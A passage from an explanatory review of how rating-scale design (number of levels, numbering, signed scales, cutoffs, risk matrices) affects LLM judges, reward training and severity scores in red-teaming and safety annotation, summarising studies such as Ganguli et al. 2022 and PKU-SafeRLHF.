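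The printed prompts differ in two ways besides the rating scale, although Zhang and colleagues write that they held everything else fixed. Under the true-or-false prompt, the judge must fail an answer that misses any part of a criterion, while under the 0–10 prompt it gives partial credit. The true-or-false prompt also puts the explanation before the verdict, while the 0–10 prompt puts the score first.

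A separate experiment in the same paper helps to estimate the effect of the order, because it moved the verdict before the explanation while keeping true-or-false marking. The average changes in test scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, were:

| Change from the standard prompt | Stronger judge | Weaker judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 scores, listed before the explanation | +1.1 | +0.4 |
| True or false, placed before the explanation | Less than +0.1 | +1.8 |

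With the stronger judge, the order hardly mattered, so the gain probably came from the finer scale or the partial credit. With the weaker judge, the order alone produced a larger gain than all the changes together, which suggests that 0–10 scoring may have hurt. This would fit the simulations by Sun and colleagues, in which extra levels help only while raters can tell them apart. However, the differences are small, and the scores varied by a similar amount between repeated runs.

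Garg and colleagues found a much larger effect in the opposite direction. They trained a model to rate two solutions to a coding problem, rewarding it for rating the correct one higher. One version used four levels (−2, −1, 1 and 2), and the other used whole numbers from 0 to 10. On new coding problems, the 4-level model was right in 56% of attempts and the 0–10 model in 37%. On mathematics problems, which neither had trained on, the figures were 53% and 50%. When the models had 16 attempts at each coding problem, though, the 0–10 model was right at least once on 85% of problems and the 4-level model on 83%.

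In this experiment, the model being trained was also the rater, so changing the scale changed its task as well as its reward. The 4-level version also had negative numbers and no midpoint. Garg and colleagues think that fine scales weaken learning because they give many small partial credits, but the experiment can't separate this effect from the effects of the other changes.

Two further comparisons are harder to interpret because each changed more than the number of levels. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that continuous "soft" scores from a 5-level scale reached higher training rewards earlier than whole-number scores from a 10-level scale, but a higher reward on a different scale need not mean better answers. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) found that a single graded score gave frequent but noisy feedback, and that adding up true-or-false criteria led to the best results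 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. That comparison also changed what the judge assessed.

*Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) best isolates the effect of the number of reward levels, although its experiment did not use a judge with a rating scale. It trained a model to find items on a computer screen, with rewards between −1 and 1 divided into 2, 4, 6 or 8 levels. Average scores on three benchmarks were 65.1, 65.2, 65.2 and 64.8, respectively, so the number of levels made almost no difference. The number of options on a judge's scale could still matter, because adding options can change how the judge rates as well as how finely the reward is rounded.

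## Severity scores in red-teaming and safety annotation

Developers use safety ratings in training and also publish them as findings. If a developer reports that 2% of a chatbot's outputs were severe, the figure depends on what "severe" covers and on which other levels the raters could have chosen.

### Anthropic's 2022 attack ratings

Red teaming means trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large effort at the AI company Anthropic, in which 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attempts to get harmful responses from the company's models. About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attempts, so their thresholds shaped most of the ratings.

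After each conversation, the worker rated how successful they had been at making the model say something bad, from 0 ("Not successful") to 4 ("Very successful"). This scale measures success rather than severity, so a worker who wanted a mild insult and got one could fairly give a 4. Ganguli and colleagues also tried asking how harmful the responses were, but they saw no clear signals in the answers and did not report them.

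The success ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale, with more at 0 than at 4. Many workers apparently treated the five levels almost as a yes-or-no question. Any tendency they had to use every level equally was too weak to fill the middle of the scale.

Three reviewers then rated a random sample of 1,000 attacks on the same scale. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree:

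| Raters | Ratings | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker and three reviewers | 0 to 4 | 0.32 |
| Attacker and three reviewers | Success (3 or 4) or failure | 0.49 |
| Three reviewers only | Success (3 or 4) or failure | 0.55 |

They call this poor to fair agreement. Fleiss's kappa treats a 3 against a 4 as just as large a disagreement as a 0 against a 4, so the rise from 0.32 to 0.49 doesn't prove that the five levels were useless. Merging 3 and 4 removes the disagreements between them, but also any real difference the raters saw between a partial and a complete success.

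The choice of measure affected one of the main findings. Larger models were no harder to attack than smaller ones according to the workers' ratings. When Ganguli and colleagues scored the conversations with a reward model for harmlessness, however, models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew. The workers' ratings were noisy enough to hide a trend, but the reward model's scores may exaggerate it, since those models had been trained to raise those scores.

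### Severity levels with written definitions

Later datasets grade the harm itself. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, present 265,000 pairs of questions and answers, with a severity level for each unsafe pair. They define the levels by the harm's impact and by who would have to deal with it:

| Level | Impact | Response needed |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight personal discomfort or limited social impact, within the law | Simple personal measures |
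| Moderate | Noticeable damage to individuals, possibly death; may be illegal | Government or professional agency |
| Severe | Large-scale casualties, losses or damage affecting groups | National or international resources |

On this scale, an answer that could kill one person is "moderate". Annotators using the everyday meaning of the word would surely call it severe, so the scale works only if they follow the definition rather than the label. The chatbot's advice about a missed dose of blood-pressure medicine could never be rated severe either, because it harms one person at a time, even though the chatbot may repeat it to thousands of people.

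The number of levels also varies by topic. Ji and colleagues sort harms into 19 categories, and their guidelines list no severe form of copyright infringement and no minor form of human trafficking. An annotator who starts by assuming that cases divide evenly among the available levels would expect half of the trafficking cases to be severe, compared with a third of the violence cases. Trafficking probably deserves higher ratings, but we can't tell from the ratings alone how much of the difference comes from the missing level.

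The scale shaped the data before any annotator saw it. Language models wrote 77.6% of the questions, and Ji and colleagues told them to write three at a time, in order of increasing harm from minor to severe. If the models complied, a third of these questions were written for each level. If the scale had split "severe" into two levels and the models had been told to write four questions at a time, half would have been written for the top two levels. This would raise the combined share of severe cases as partition dependence would, but it isn't partition dependence, because no rater's judgment would have changed. The share of severe cases in such a dataset is therefore poor evidence of how often users meet severe harm. The final shares also depend on the answers, because a model can respond safely to a dangerous question.

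GPT-4 suggested labels to the annotators, who then made their own decisions. Pairs of reviewers, including GPT-4, agreed on 82% to 88% of cases. These figures are much higher than Ganguli and colleagues' kappas, but they are not corrected for chance, and people who have seen the same suggestion will tend to agree with it and with each other.

Ji and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the levels. It found 85% of the moderate cases, 64% of the severe ones and 47% of the minor ones. Minor harm may be hard to distinguish from no harm, or the training data may have included too few minor cases.

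### How groups of raters differ

A written definition helps only if raters apply it the same way, and many safety teams deliberately ask raters for their own views instead. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) studied a dataset in which people of different ethnicities, ages and genders rated AI-generated images from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). Trained raters had marked the same images safe or unsafe according to guidelines.

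Mishra and colleagues tested whether each group generally scored unsafe images higher than safe ones, and whether every step up the scale was informative. For the second test, they took all the images a group had given a certain score and calculated what share of them the trained raters had marked unsafe. If 20% of a group's 1s, 50% of its 2s and 80% of its 3s were unsafe, for example, every step would be informative.

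The groups separated safe from unsafe images about equally well, but the steps between their scores differed. Latinx and East Asian raters' scores rose least consistently with the guidelines. Among East Asian raters, the share of unsafe images did not rise steadily from a score of 1 to a score of 3. An analyst who averages the scores would still count a 3 as three times a 1.

This doesn't make those raters worse judges, because the measure describes how well a group fits a chosen standard. When Mishra and colleagues replaced the guidelines with the views of the other raters, Black raters had the least consistent steps instead. Mishra and colleagues warn against using the measure to exclude anyone. A group that sees no need to distinguish 2 from 3, and so skips one of them, will also tend to score lower, because a level that a group never uses adds nothing to its score.

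A second dataset contained 107,620 online comments rated for toxicity on five levels. Raters aged 18 to 24 did best on the two measures combined. An earlier analysis of the same data had suggested that younger people know the slang better, because the comments came from websites they use most.

If that is right, splitting a level should move older raters' scores more than younger raters' scores, because people with less knowledge rely more on equal shares. The gap between the groups would change with the scale. Mishra and colleagues' data can't show whether this happens, because all the raters used the same five levels.

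### Splitting "severe" in two

Take the four-level severity scale from earlier, on which raters marked 10 of 100 outputs as severe. Suppose the safety team splits "severe" into "severe" and "critical". Rounding alone would leave the total at 10, with perhaps 6 severe and 4 critical. With a weight of 0.3 on equal shares, the linear model predicts the same 4.5-point rise as when "moderate" was split:

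| | Before the split | After, rounding only | After, with a weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe or worse | 10% | 10% | 14.5% |
| Top level only | 10% | 4% | 7% |

The same split can therefore make a chatbot look more dangerous or less dangerous. A team that reports "severe or worse" would see an increase of almost half, while one that reports only the top level would see a decrease.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia et al., 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that an evaluator counts as successful, and 21 reported harm scores. Only five developed their own definition of harm. Researchers who score attempts on a scale have to pick a cutoff to get a success rate, and some count only the maximum score as a success.

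Wan and colleagues tested how much the cutoff matters by having GPT-4o score 1,040 responses from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. One of the researchers also labelled every response by hand and got 4.6%, though her labels differed from GPT-4o's on some responses. With a different prompt and a scale from 0 to 10, changing the cutoff only moved the rate between 5.6% and 6.2%, because nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 10.

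These figures also limit how strong any pull toward equal use of the levels could have been. If the pull has weight w, each of the five levels should get at least w/5 of the scores. Only 1.3% of the responses got a 5, so w was at most 0.065 on average. This is far below the 0.3 in the example, but most of the responses were easy to judge. All eight evaluators rejected 918 of them, and the weight may have been larger on the 112 they disagreed on.

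Human annotators may behave differently, but none of these red-teaming and annotation studies tested this by having comparable raters score the same outputs on two scales, one with a severity level split in two. The 4.5-point rise is therefore a prediction. Detecting a rise of that size would take about 830 independent ratings on each scale.

Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety service offers one severity scale in two versions. Its classifier rates text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm from 0 to 7. Customers can instead request a shorter scale of 0, 2, 4 and 6, in which, according to the documentation, "each two adjacent levels are mapped to a single level".

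Merging the levels cannot produce partition dependence, because the service does it after the classifier has chosen a level. The share of text rated 6 on the four-level scale always equals the combined share of 6s and 7s on the eight-level scale. People shown four options instead of eight would have to choose again, and might choose differently. Merging does lower averages, though. Text spread evenly over the eight levels averages 3.5 before merging and 3 after.

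### What each level counts for

Averages also depend on the number attached to each level. Suppose 10% of system A's outputs are at level 4 and the rest are at 0, while 50% of system B's outputs are at level 1 and the rest are at 0. With the levels numbered 0 to 4, A averages 0.4 and B averages 0.5, so B looks worse. If a level 4 output counts as 25, A averages 2.5, five times B's unchanged average of 0.5, so A looks worse.

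Both calculations use the same outputs and levels. The ranking depends only on whether a level 4 output is more than five times as bad as a level 1 output. Numbering the levels 0 to 4 makes it four times as bad, without anyone having considered whether it is. That ratio would be strange if level 1 is an insult and level 4 is usable help with a mass killing.

If one system has a larger share of outputs than another at or above every level, it is worse under any numbering that rises with severity. Neither A nor B meets this condition, because B has more outputs at level 1 or above (50% against 10%) and A has more at level 4 (10% against none). Publishing the share at each level, rather than only an average, lets readers check this and apply their own weights.

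Anthropic's more recent scale for grading jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, explicitly rules out equal steps. The company released it as an early draft in the summer of 2026, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. The scale covers only cybersecurity and has five levels, numbered 0 to 4: None, Low, Medium, High and Critical. Anthropic intends the levels to be "exponential rather than linear", with each one "several times more serious than the last".

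If each step triples the seriousness, levels 1 to 4 count as 1, 3, 9 and 27. System A then averages 2.7 and System B averages 0.5. A comes out worse whenever each step multiplies seriousness by more than about 1.7, and "several times" is well above that. Averaging the printed numbers 0 to 4 gives the opposite ranking from the one Anthropic's description implies.

A jailbreak's level starts from a sum of four scores:

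- how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to use
- how easy it is to find

Adding scores is consistent with exponential levels if each point represents multiplying the risk by the same factor. Adding points then corresponds to multiplying risks, just as adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying numbers. For this to work, a point for discoverability must represent the same proportional increase in risk as a point for new capabilities, and Anthropic does not present evidence that it does.

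Adding the scores together could give a high level to a jailbreak that offers attackers nothing new, simply because it is easy to find. Anthropic prevents this by stopping the scoring and assigning level 0 when the first score is 0. Reviewers may also raise the final level above the calculated one, but they may not lower it. This makes sense for a warning system, but it lets reviewers correct only those mistakes that make a jailbreak look too mild, so the published levels will tend to be too high.

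The design of severity scores is still changing. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a rating system that also covers capability gains, scope and ease of use, as Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*.

### Risk matrices, and the case for coarse levels

Other safety teams combine ratings in a table. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) recommends scoring the user's request separately from the model's response, and using both scores to decide how serious a finding is. This resembles a risk matrix, a table that companies and governments have long used to turn a frequency rating and a severity rating into a priority.

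Cox (2008) analyzed risk matrices mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. Very different risks can fall in the same cell, and a smaller risk can get a higher priority than a larger one. When severe hazards tend to be rare and mild ones common, following the matrix can be worse than choosing at random.

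For example, suppose a team rates attacks from 0 to 1 on how often they work and on how much harm they do when they work, and calls scores below 0.5 low and the rest high. Attacks that score low on both get low priority, those that score high on only one get medium priority, and those that score high on both get high priority.

| | How often it works | Harm when it works | Expected harm | Priority |
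|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack X | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |
| Attack Y | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.09 | Medium |

The matrix ranks Y first, although X's expected harm is over 50% higher. For both X and Y, frequency and harm add up to 0.75. If that were true of every attack, all the medium-priority attacks would do less expected harm than all the low-priority ones, and the team would rank every such pair in the wrong order. Real attacks won't follow this rule exactly, but the most harmful attacks on AI systems plausibly succeed least often, because developers put their strongest safeguards around the worst harms.

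Better design solves only part of the problem. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains when a matrix agrees with a numerical ranking. One condition is that every hazard in the top category must carry more risk than every hazard in the bottom one. The matrix above meets this condition because attacks that are high on both ratings have an expected harm of at least 0.25 and attacks that are low on both have less. The mistakes all involve the middle category, which the condition doesn't cover.

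Defenders of coarse levels can reply that a safety team needs to make decisions rather than measure severity precisely. Microsoft lets customers set its content filter to act on low severity and above, medium and above, or high only. With only these three settings, knowing that a text is a 4.3 rather than a 4.1 would not change what the filter does. Ji and colleagues' levels have a similar practical basis, since they depend on whether the harm calls for a personal, professional or national response.

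The reply also counts against Cox's example. To calculate expected harm, a team must know how often an attack will work in real use and put harm on a numerical scale, and red teams can seldom do either. A team may also have good reason to deal with Y first if it cares more about preventing the worst outcomes than about reducing average harm.

But the reply covers only the decision a team designed its levels for. It doesn't justify averaging the levels or using them to divide a budget, because two jailbreaks rated "high" may differ tenfold in the damage they could do. Cox argues that the categories of a risk matrix can't support effective resource allocation.

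Any effect of the scale also matters more when a decision depends on whether a rating falls above or below a boundary between levels. If a filter blocks everything that annotators would call severe or worse, the predicted rise from 10% to 14.5% would mean blocking 45 more outputs per thousand, even though the chatbot had not changed. Tying each level to a different action should help, because annotators would then decide whether an output needs to be blocked, and adding a "critical" level would not change that decision.

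## Language-model judges given the same text on different scales

A language-model judge is easier to test for scale effects than a person, because it can score the same text on many scales without remembering its earlier scores. Three experiments from 2026 tested models this way. Jo and colleagues compared each model's scores across scales, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared models' scores on four scales with human ratings. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had people as well as models score on more than one scale.

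| | Jo and colleagues | Vaugrante and Hagendorff | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 1,700 news sentences, 5,000 film reviews, 5,000 online comments | 501 sentences for sentiment, 521 for toxicity | 150 items from six benchmarks |
| Models | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| Scales | 16, with 3 to 21 points | 1 to 7, −3 to +3, 0 to 1, 0 to 100 | 0 to 5, 0 to 10, 0 to 100 |
| Fractional scores | On half the scales | Only on 0 to 1 | On every scale |
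| Human ratings | Existing labels, for a side analysis | 10 or 15 people per sentence, always on 1 to 7 | 12 people, on all three scales |

The studies seem to conflict. Jo and colleagues found that the scale changes how a fifth of texts are classified, while Vaugrante and Hagendorff consider most judges reliable whatever their design. Li and colleagues found that judges agreed best with people on the 0 to 5 scale, but Vaugrante and Hagendorff found slightly better results on finer scales.

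### How far scores and categories move

Jo and colleagues built their 16 scales from three features: format (any number or whole numbers only), range (3, 5, 11 or 21 points) and sign (centred on zero or without negative numbers). They compared only the 40 pairs of scales that differ in a single feature, such as whole numbers from 0 to 10 and whole numbers from −5 to +5.

They used two measures. Numerical sensitivity is the average distance between a text's two normalized scores:

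(1/N) Σ |zᵢ,ₛ − zᵢ,ₜ|

where N is the number of texts, and zᵢ,ₛ and zᵢ,ₜ are the normalized scores of text *i* on scales *s* and *t*. Semantic sensitivity is the share of texts whose category changes. The categories are equal thirds of the normalized range, which for toxicity stand for "not toxic", "moderately toxic" and "extremely toxic". A text that moves from 0.32 to 0.35 changes category, but one that moves from 0.70 to 0.90 does not.

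| Feature changed | Numerical sensitivity | Semantic sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Range | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Sign | 0.085 | 20.3% |

The averages combine tasks with very different results. Depending on the feature, 29% to 40% of texts changed category for toxicity, 13% to 15% for political leaning and 8% to 10% for sentiment. The task explained 59% of the variation in semantic sensitivity, and the choice of model only about 1%.

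Rounding can produce many of these category changes. Suppose a judge places each impression on a line from 0 to 1 and rounds it to the nearest level. On a 3-point scale, the middle level covers every impression between 0.25 and 0.75, which is half the line. On a 5-point scale, the only level in the middle third covers a quarter of the line. If impressions were spread evenly, switching between these two scales would change the category of 25% of texts without any change in judgment. The average across all six pairs of ranges is 13%.

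When Jo and colleagues changed the range of the scale, 21.5% of texts changed category on whole-number scales and 14.9% did on scales that allowed any number. The 13% figure is only a rough guide because real impressions are not spread evenly, but it suggests that rounding matters a lot on whole-number scales. Some of the remaining changes must be ordinary variation between runs, but Jo and colleagues did not repeat a scale to measure it.

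### Why negative numbers suit toxicity badly

Including negative numbers in the scale had its most striking effect on toxicity ratings. On scales that allowed any number, models put 12% to 22% of comments in the top third when the scale had no negative numbers, and 47% to 52% when it was centred on zero.

Jo and colleagues instructed the models to give the lowest score to a text with no toxicity. On a scale from −5 to +5, −5 therefore means no toxicity and 0 means moderate toxicity, but the models seemed to treat 0 as the boundary of "not toxic". Suppose a judge finds a comment 40% as toxic as the worst possible one. On a scale from 0 to 10, it gives a 4, which normalizes to 0.4 and falls in the middle third. If it counts up from 0 on the signed scale, it gives +2, which normalizes to 0.7 and falls in the top third. This misreading turns a normalized score of z into 0.5 + z/2, so every text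 that should score above 1/3 ends up in the top third.

The human labels would put 43% of the comments in the top third, closer to the result on the signed scales. But the labels record what share of people called a comment toxic, not how toxic it was, so this does not show that the signed scales are more accurate.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff's results show the same problem. For each scale, they tested 30 judges, combining ten models with three prompts, and converted all scores to the 1 to 7 scale that people had used. A judge's bias is its average difference from the human ratings, and its error is the average size of the difference on individual sentences. The table averages the size of the bias, ignoring its direction, and the error over the 30 judges:

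| Scale | Toxicity bias | Toxicity error | Sentiment bias | Sentiment error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| −3 to +3 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

The first two scales both have seven levels, so comparing them shows the effect of the numbering alone. The numbering made almost no difference for sentiment, which is bipolar, so negative numbers can stand for negative feelings and zero for neutral ones. Toxicity, like harm, is unipolar.

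Some shifts were much larger than the average. For one combination of model and prompt, changing the scale moved the toxicity bias by 0.93 points, or 15.5% of the range. Among the other scales, excluding the signed one, the largest shift was 0.29 points. Most judges did not completely misread the signed scale, though. A judge that gives a harmless sentence 0 instead of −3 scores it 3 points too high, so doing this for one sentence in ten would be enough to produce a bias of 0.3.

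Negative numbers seem to affect scores less when judges rate the quality of answers. Kim and colleagues used scales from 0 to 10 and from −5 to +5, among others, on six benchmarks. On five of the benchmarks, average normalized scores on these two scales differed by at most 2 points out of 100. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chatbot prompts, the average was 4.3 points higher on the −5 to +5 scale. Quality is arguably bipolar, since an answer can be bad as well as good.

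The explanation still needs a better test, because toxicity was the only unipolar quality in either toxicity experiment. Toxicity is also more subjective than sentiment, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff's human raters agreed less about it. Asking judges to rate both the anger and the overall mood of the same reviews would compare a unipolar quality with a bipolar one.

### Agreement on order and agreement on level

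Correlations can stay high when scores shift up or down overall, whether the raters are language models or people. Suppose people give three answers normalized scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and a language-model judge gives them 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. The rank and Pearson correlations are both 1, even though each of the judge's scores is 0.2 higher than the people's score.

Li and colleagues therefore used the intraclass correlation. As Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, explain, it is the variance of interest divided by the total variance. Here, the variance of interest comes from real differences between the answers. The absolute-agreement version counts a gap between the raters' averages as unwanted variance. In the example, the variance between answers is 0.09 and the variance between the two raters' averages is 0.02, so the intraclass correlation is

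0.09 / (0.09 + 0.02) ≈ 0.82

Another version measures consistency, so it ignores the gap and gives 1. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both versions when such a gap exists, because a higher value for consistency is a sign of systematic error.

Consistency is enough for ranking answers, but a safety filter that blocks everything above a certain severity needs absolute agreement. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* makes the same distinction for attractiveness ratings.

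### People and models on three scales

Li and colleagues had 12 graduate students rate 25 items from each of six benchmarks. The tasks included judging toxicity, the similarity of two sentences, and the quality of summaries and chatbot answers. Each student used all three scales, with about a week or more between sessions on the same benchmark. The researchers then compared the students' average scores with the average scores of six models:

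| Scale | Reliability of people's average | Reliability of models' average | Agreement between people and models | Average difference, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The first three columns of figures are intraclass correlations. Agreement between people and models was highest on the 0 to 5 scale, but only 0.013 higher than on the 0 to 100 scale. With 150 items, a rough 95% confidence interval around 0.853 runs from 0.80 to 0.89. The differences between scales are estimated more precisely than this interval suggests, because the scales share the same items, but Li and colleagues report no intervals for those differences. The best scale also varied by task, with 0 to 100 best for sentence similarity and 0 to 10 best for chatbot answers. With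 only 25 items per task, these differences could easily be due to chance.

The weaker result for 0 to 10 may come from the people rather than the models. The six men agreed with one another less on this scale (0.836) than on 0 to 5 (0.904) or 0 to 100 (0.898). The six women's agreement was 0.932, almost the same as on 0 to 5. On the 0 to 10 scale, the men's average also matched the models less well than the women's did (0.751 against 0.805). In such small groups, one or two people who used the scale unusually could have caused this.

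Intraclass correlations are also hard to compare across tasks, because the same disagreement lowers them more when the items get similar scores. On the 0 to 5 scale, the average difference between people and models was 8.5% of the scale for chatbot answers and 13.0% for toxicity, yet the intraclass correlation was lower for chatbot answers (0.517) than for toxicity (0.862). If people had scored the three answers in the earlier example 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the same shift of 0.2 would have given an intraclass correlation of 0.33 instead of 0.82.

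This also helps to explain why toxicity ratings look stable in Li and colleagues' results, although Jo and colleagues found toxicity the most sensitive task. Li and colleagues measured how well each model agreed with itself across the three scales, using the full benchmarks. The average intraclass correlation was 0.949 for toxicity and 0.740 for chatbot answers. But they used no negative numbers, which cause the largest known problem with toxicity ratings. Their measure can also make moderate changes look small. When Jo and colleagues changed the range of scales that allowed any number, scores moved by 0.068 on average. If normalized scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, random changes of that average size would still give an intraclass correlation of about 0.96.

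### Whether finer scales help

Vaugrante and Hagendorff found an average error of 0.44 points on their two finer scales and 0.55 on the two coarser ones. The signed scale accounts for part of the gap, and rounding probably explains most of the rest. The average of several human ratings is often a fraction, such as 3.4, which a judge limited to whole numbers cannot match.

On the 0 to 100 scale, the average error for sentiment was 0.33 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, rounding the scores to whole points on the 1 to 7 scale would raise the average error to about 0.40, close to the actual 0.41 on that scale. For toxicity, rounding would raise it from 0.54 to about 0.59, and the actual figure was 0.61. The judges' impressions may therefore have been almost equally accurate on both scales.

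Li and colleagues' preference for 0 to 5 does not contradict this, because they allowed fractions on every scale. A judge could give 3.25 out of 5, so the 0 to 5 scale was not necessarily coarser than 0 to 100. Their experiment tests the scale's endpoints more than the number of levels.

Extra levels help only if a judge uses them. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) compared whole-number scales from 1 to 10 and from 1 to 100. The average correlation with human ratings was 0.43 on the shorter scale and 0.38 on the longer one, where scores clustered at round numbers such as 70, 80 and 90. The newer models that Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested showed no such loss on a scale from 0 to 100.

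The form of the human ratings can also determine which scale looks best. For political leaning, Jo and colleagues compared models' scores with labels that classed news outlets as left, centre or right. Whole-number scales scored 0.58 with 3 points and 0.48 with 21 on an accuracy measure that weights the three categories equally. A judge using a scale from −10 to +10 can mark a slight leftward lean as −3, but this normalizes to 0.35 and counts as centre. For sentiment, where the reference was an average of many people's ratings, the 3-point scales did worst.

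### Whether detailed instructions help

Jo and colleagues thought a rubric might make scores steadier, but it had almost no effect. Adding one changed numerical and semantic sensitivity by at most 0.007, whichever feature of the scale they changed.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff, however, found that longer prompts reduced the bias on the signed toxicity scale. They report averages with and without that scale, from which its own bias can be calculated approximately:

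| Prompt | Toxicity bias on −3 to +3 | Average bias on the other three scales |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Short, with three examples | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Long, with a description of each level and more examples | 0.15 | 0.11 |

Differences in the instructions could explain the conflict. Jo and colleagues' rubric describes what makes a text toxic, such as insults, threats and profanity, and has the judge score each separately. A judge can follow the rubric and still be wrong about where the scale starts. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's long prompt describes what each number means and includes example sentences with their scores. Seeing a harmless sentence scored −3 makes it much harder to mistake 0 for "not toxic".

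The long prompt also added scoring principles and a step-by-step procedure, so it is unclear from the experiment which addition helped. The judges may also have learned something about the human raters from the examples, because the examples and the reference ratings came from the same survey. Even so, a developer who wants scores to mean the same thing on different scales has more reason to define the numbers than to lengthen the definition of toxicity.

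Having models reason more before answering is a weaker remedy. Jo and colleagues reran three of the models at higher reasoning settings. The share of texts that changed category when the scale's sign changed was 2.6 percentage points lower at the highest setting than at the lowest. The share that changed category when the range changed did not clearly fall.

### Whether the effect is large enough to matter

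Vaugrante and Hagendorff's average bias of 0.11 points is less than 2% of their scale, while scores in Jo and colleagues' experiment moved by about 10% of theirs. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a judge's bias is its average difference from people over about 500 sentences, and scores that are too high cancel out scores that are too low. Jo and colleagues averaged the size of each change regardless of direction. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's average error on individual sentences, which also ignores direction, was 0.49 points, or 8% of the scale.

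The studies also used different texts. Vaugrante and Hagendorff used sentences that Grok 4.1, a language model, wrote to match requested levels of toxicity or sentiment, and they left out the most toxic ones. Jo and colleagues used real comments from news sites, which are probably harder to classify. Kim and colleagues' results also suggest that changing the scale affects scores more when a task requires judgment. On tasks that required a judgment of quality, 19.9% of scores differed by more than 10 points out of 100 from those given on a 0 to 5 scale, compared with 11.8% on tasks with checkable answers.

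Developers can often tolerate these effects when they report an average over hundreds of texts, provided that the scale suits the quality being rated. The effects are more worrying when developers use ratings to remove individual comments, because errors on different comments don't cancel out. Small differences in averages can still matter when a developer compares two similar systems on different scales.

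*Judged in Company* (2026) measured how often other changes to a prompt altered judges' decisions about harm and grading. Rewording the instruction or renaming the keys, whichever had the larger effect, changed 4.2% to 8.4% of decisions, depending on the model and task. Small numerical differences between runs changed 0.5% to 2.1%. Jo and colleagues' figure of about 20% is much higher, but they used different tasks and models, and their three categories gave a score two boundaries to cross. The comparison suggests that changing the scale changes more decisions than ordinary rewording does, but only an experiment that made both changes to the same prompts could establish this.

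### What the experiments can say about partition dependence

None of the three experiments splits one level while leaving the others unchanged, so none directly tests partition dependence. Relabeling a 1 to 7 scale as −3 to +3 keeps the same seven levels, so partition dependence cannot explain the large toxicity bias. Li and colleagues' raters could give fractional scores, so they had no fixed set of levels to divide.

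Jo and colleagues' changes in range come closest, because they change the number of levels. But they divide the whole scale more finely rather than one part of it. Equal shares give a normalized average of 0.5 on every one of these scales, so the share of texts in the middle third is more informative than the average:

| Levels | Share of levels in the middle third | Share of evenly spread impressions that round into it |
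|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 50% |
| 5 | 20% | 25% |
| 11 | 27% | 30% |
| 21 | 33% | 35% |

With a weight of 0.3 on equal shares, going from 3 levels to 5 should lower the middle third's share by 4 percentage points. Rounding could lower it by up to 25 points, so a fall would not be evidence of partition dependence. Going from 3 levels to 21 separates the two effects better, because rounding should still lower the share but equal shares should leave it unchanged.

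Like the red-teaming scores, these results limit how strong any pull toward equal use of the levels could have been. On one of the whole-number toxicity scales, only 8% of comments fell in the top third, which always contains at least a third of the levels, so the weight on equal shares was at most 0.24 on that scale. A weight of 0.24 is below the 0.3 in the earlier examples but would still be large enough to distort a severity report.

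The limit applies to judges that score one text at a time. Some developers save money by putting several texts in one prompt, which lets the judge compare them. In *Judged in Company*, changing which texts appeared together altered 11% to 22% of decisions about harm and grading in the five main models. The judges were therefore no longer scoring each text independently, though this does not show that they tended to use every level equally. To test whether seeing several texts at once makes judges use the levels more equally, an experiment could split "moderate" in two and present texts singly in one condition and in groups in the other.

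## Whether language-model judges follow the rubric's words or its numbers

Each level in a rubric has a number and a description, and higher numbers normally mean better answers. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the numbers and left the descriptions alone, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent". A judge that follows the descriptions should reach the same verdicts under both numberings, but a judge that tends to output 4 whatever the descriptions say will rate an answer good under the original numbering and poor under the reversed one.

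### The reversal test

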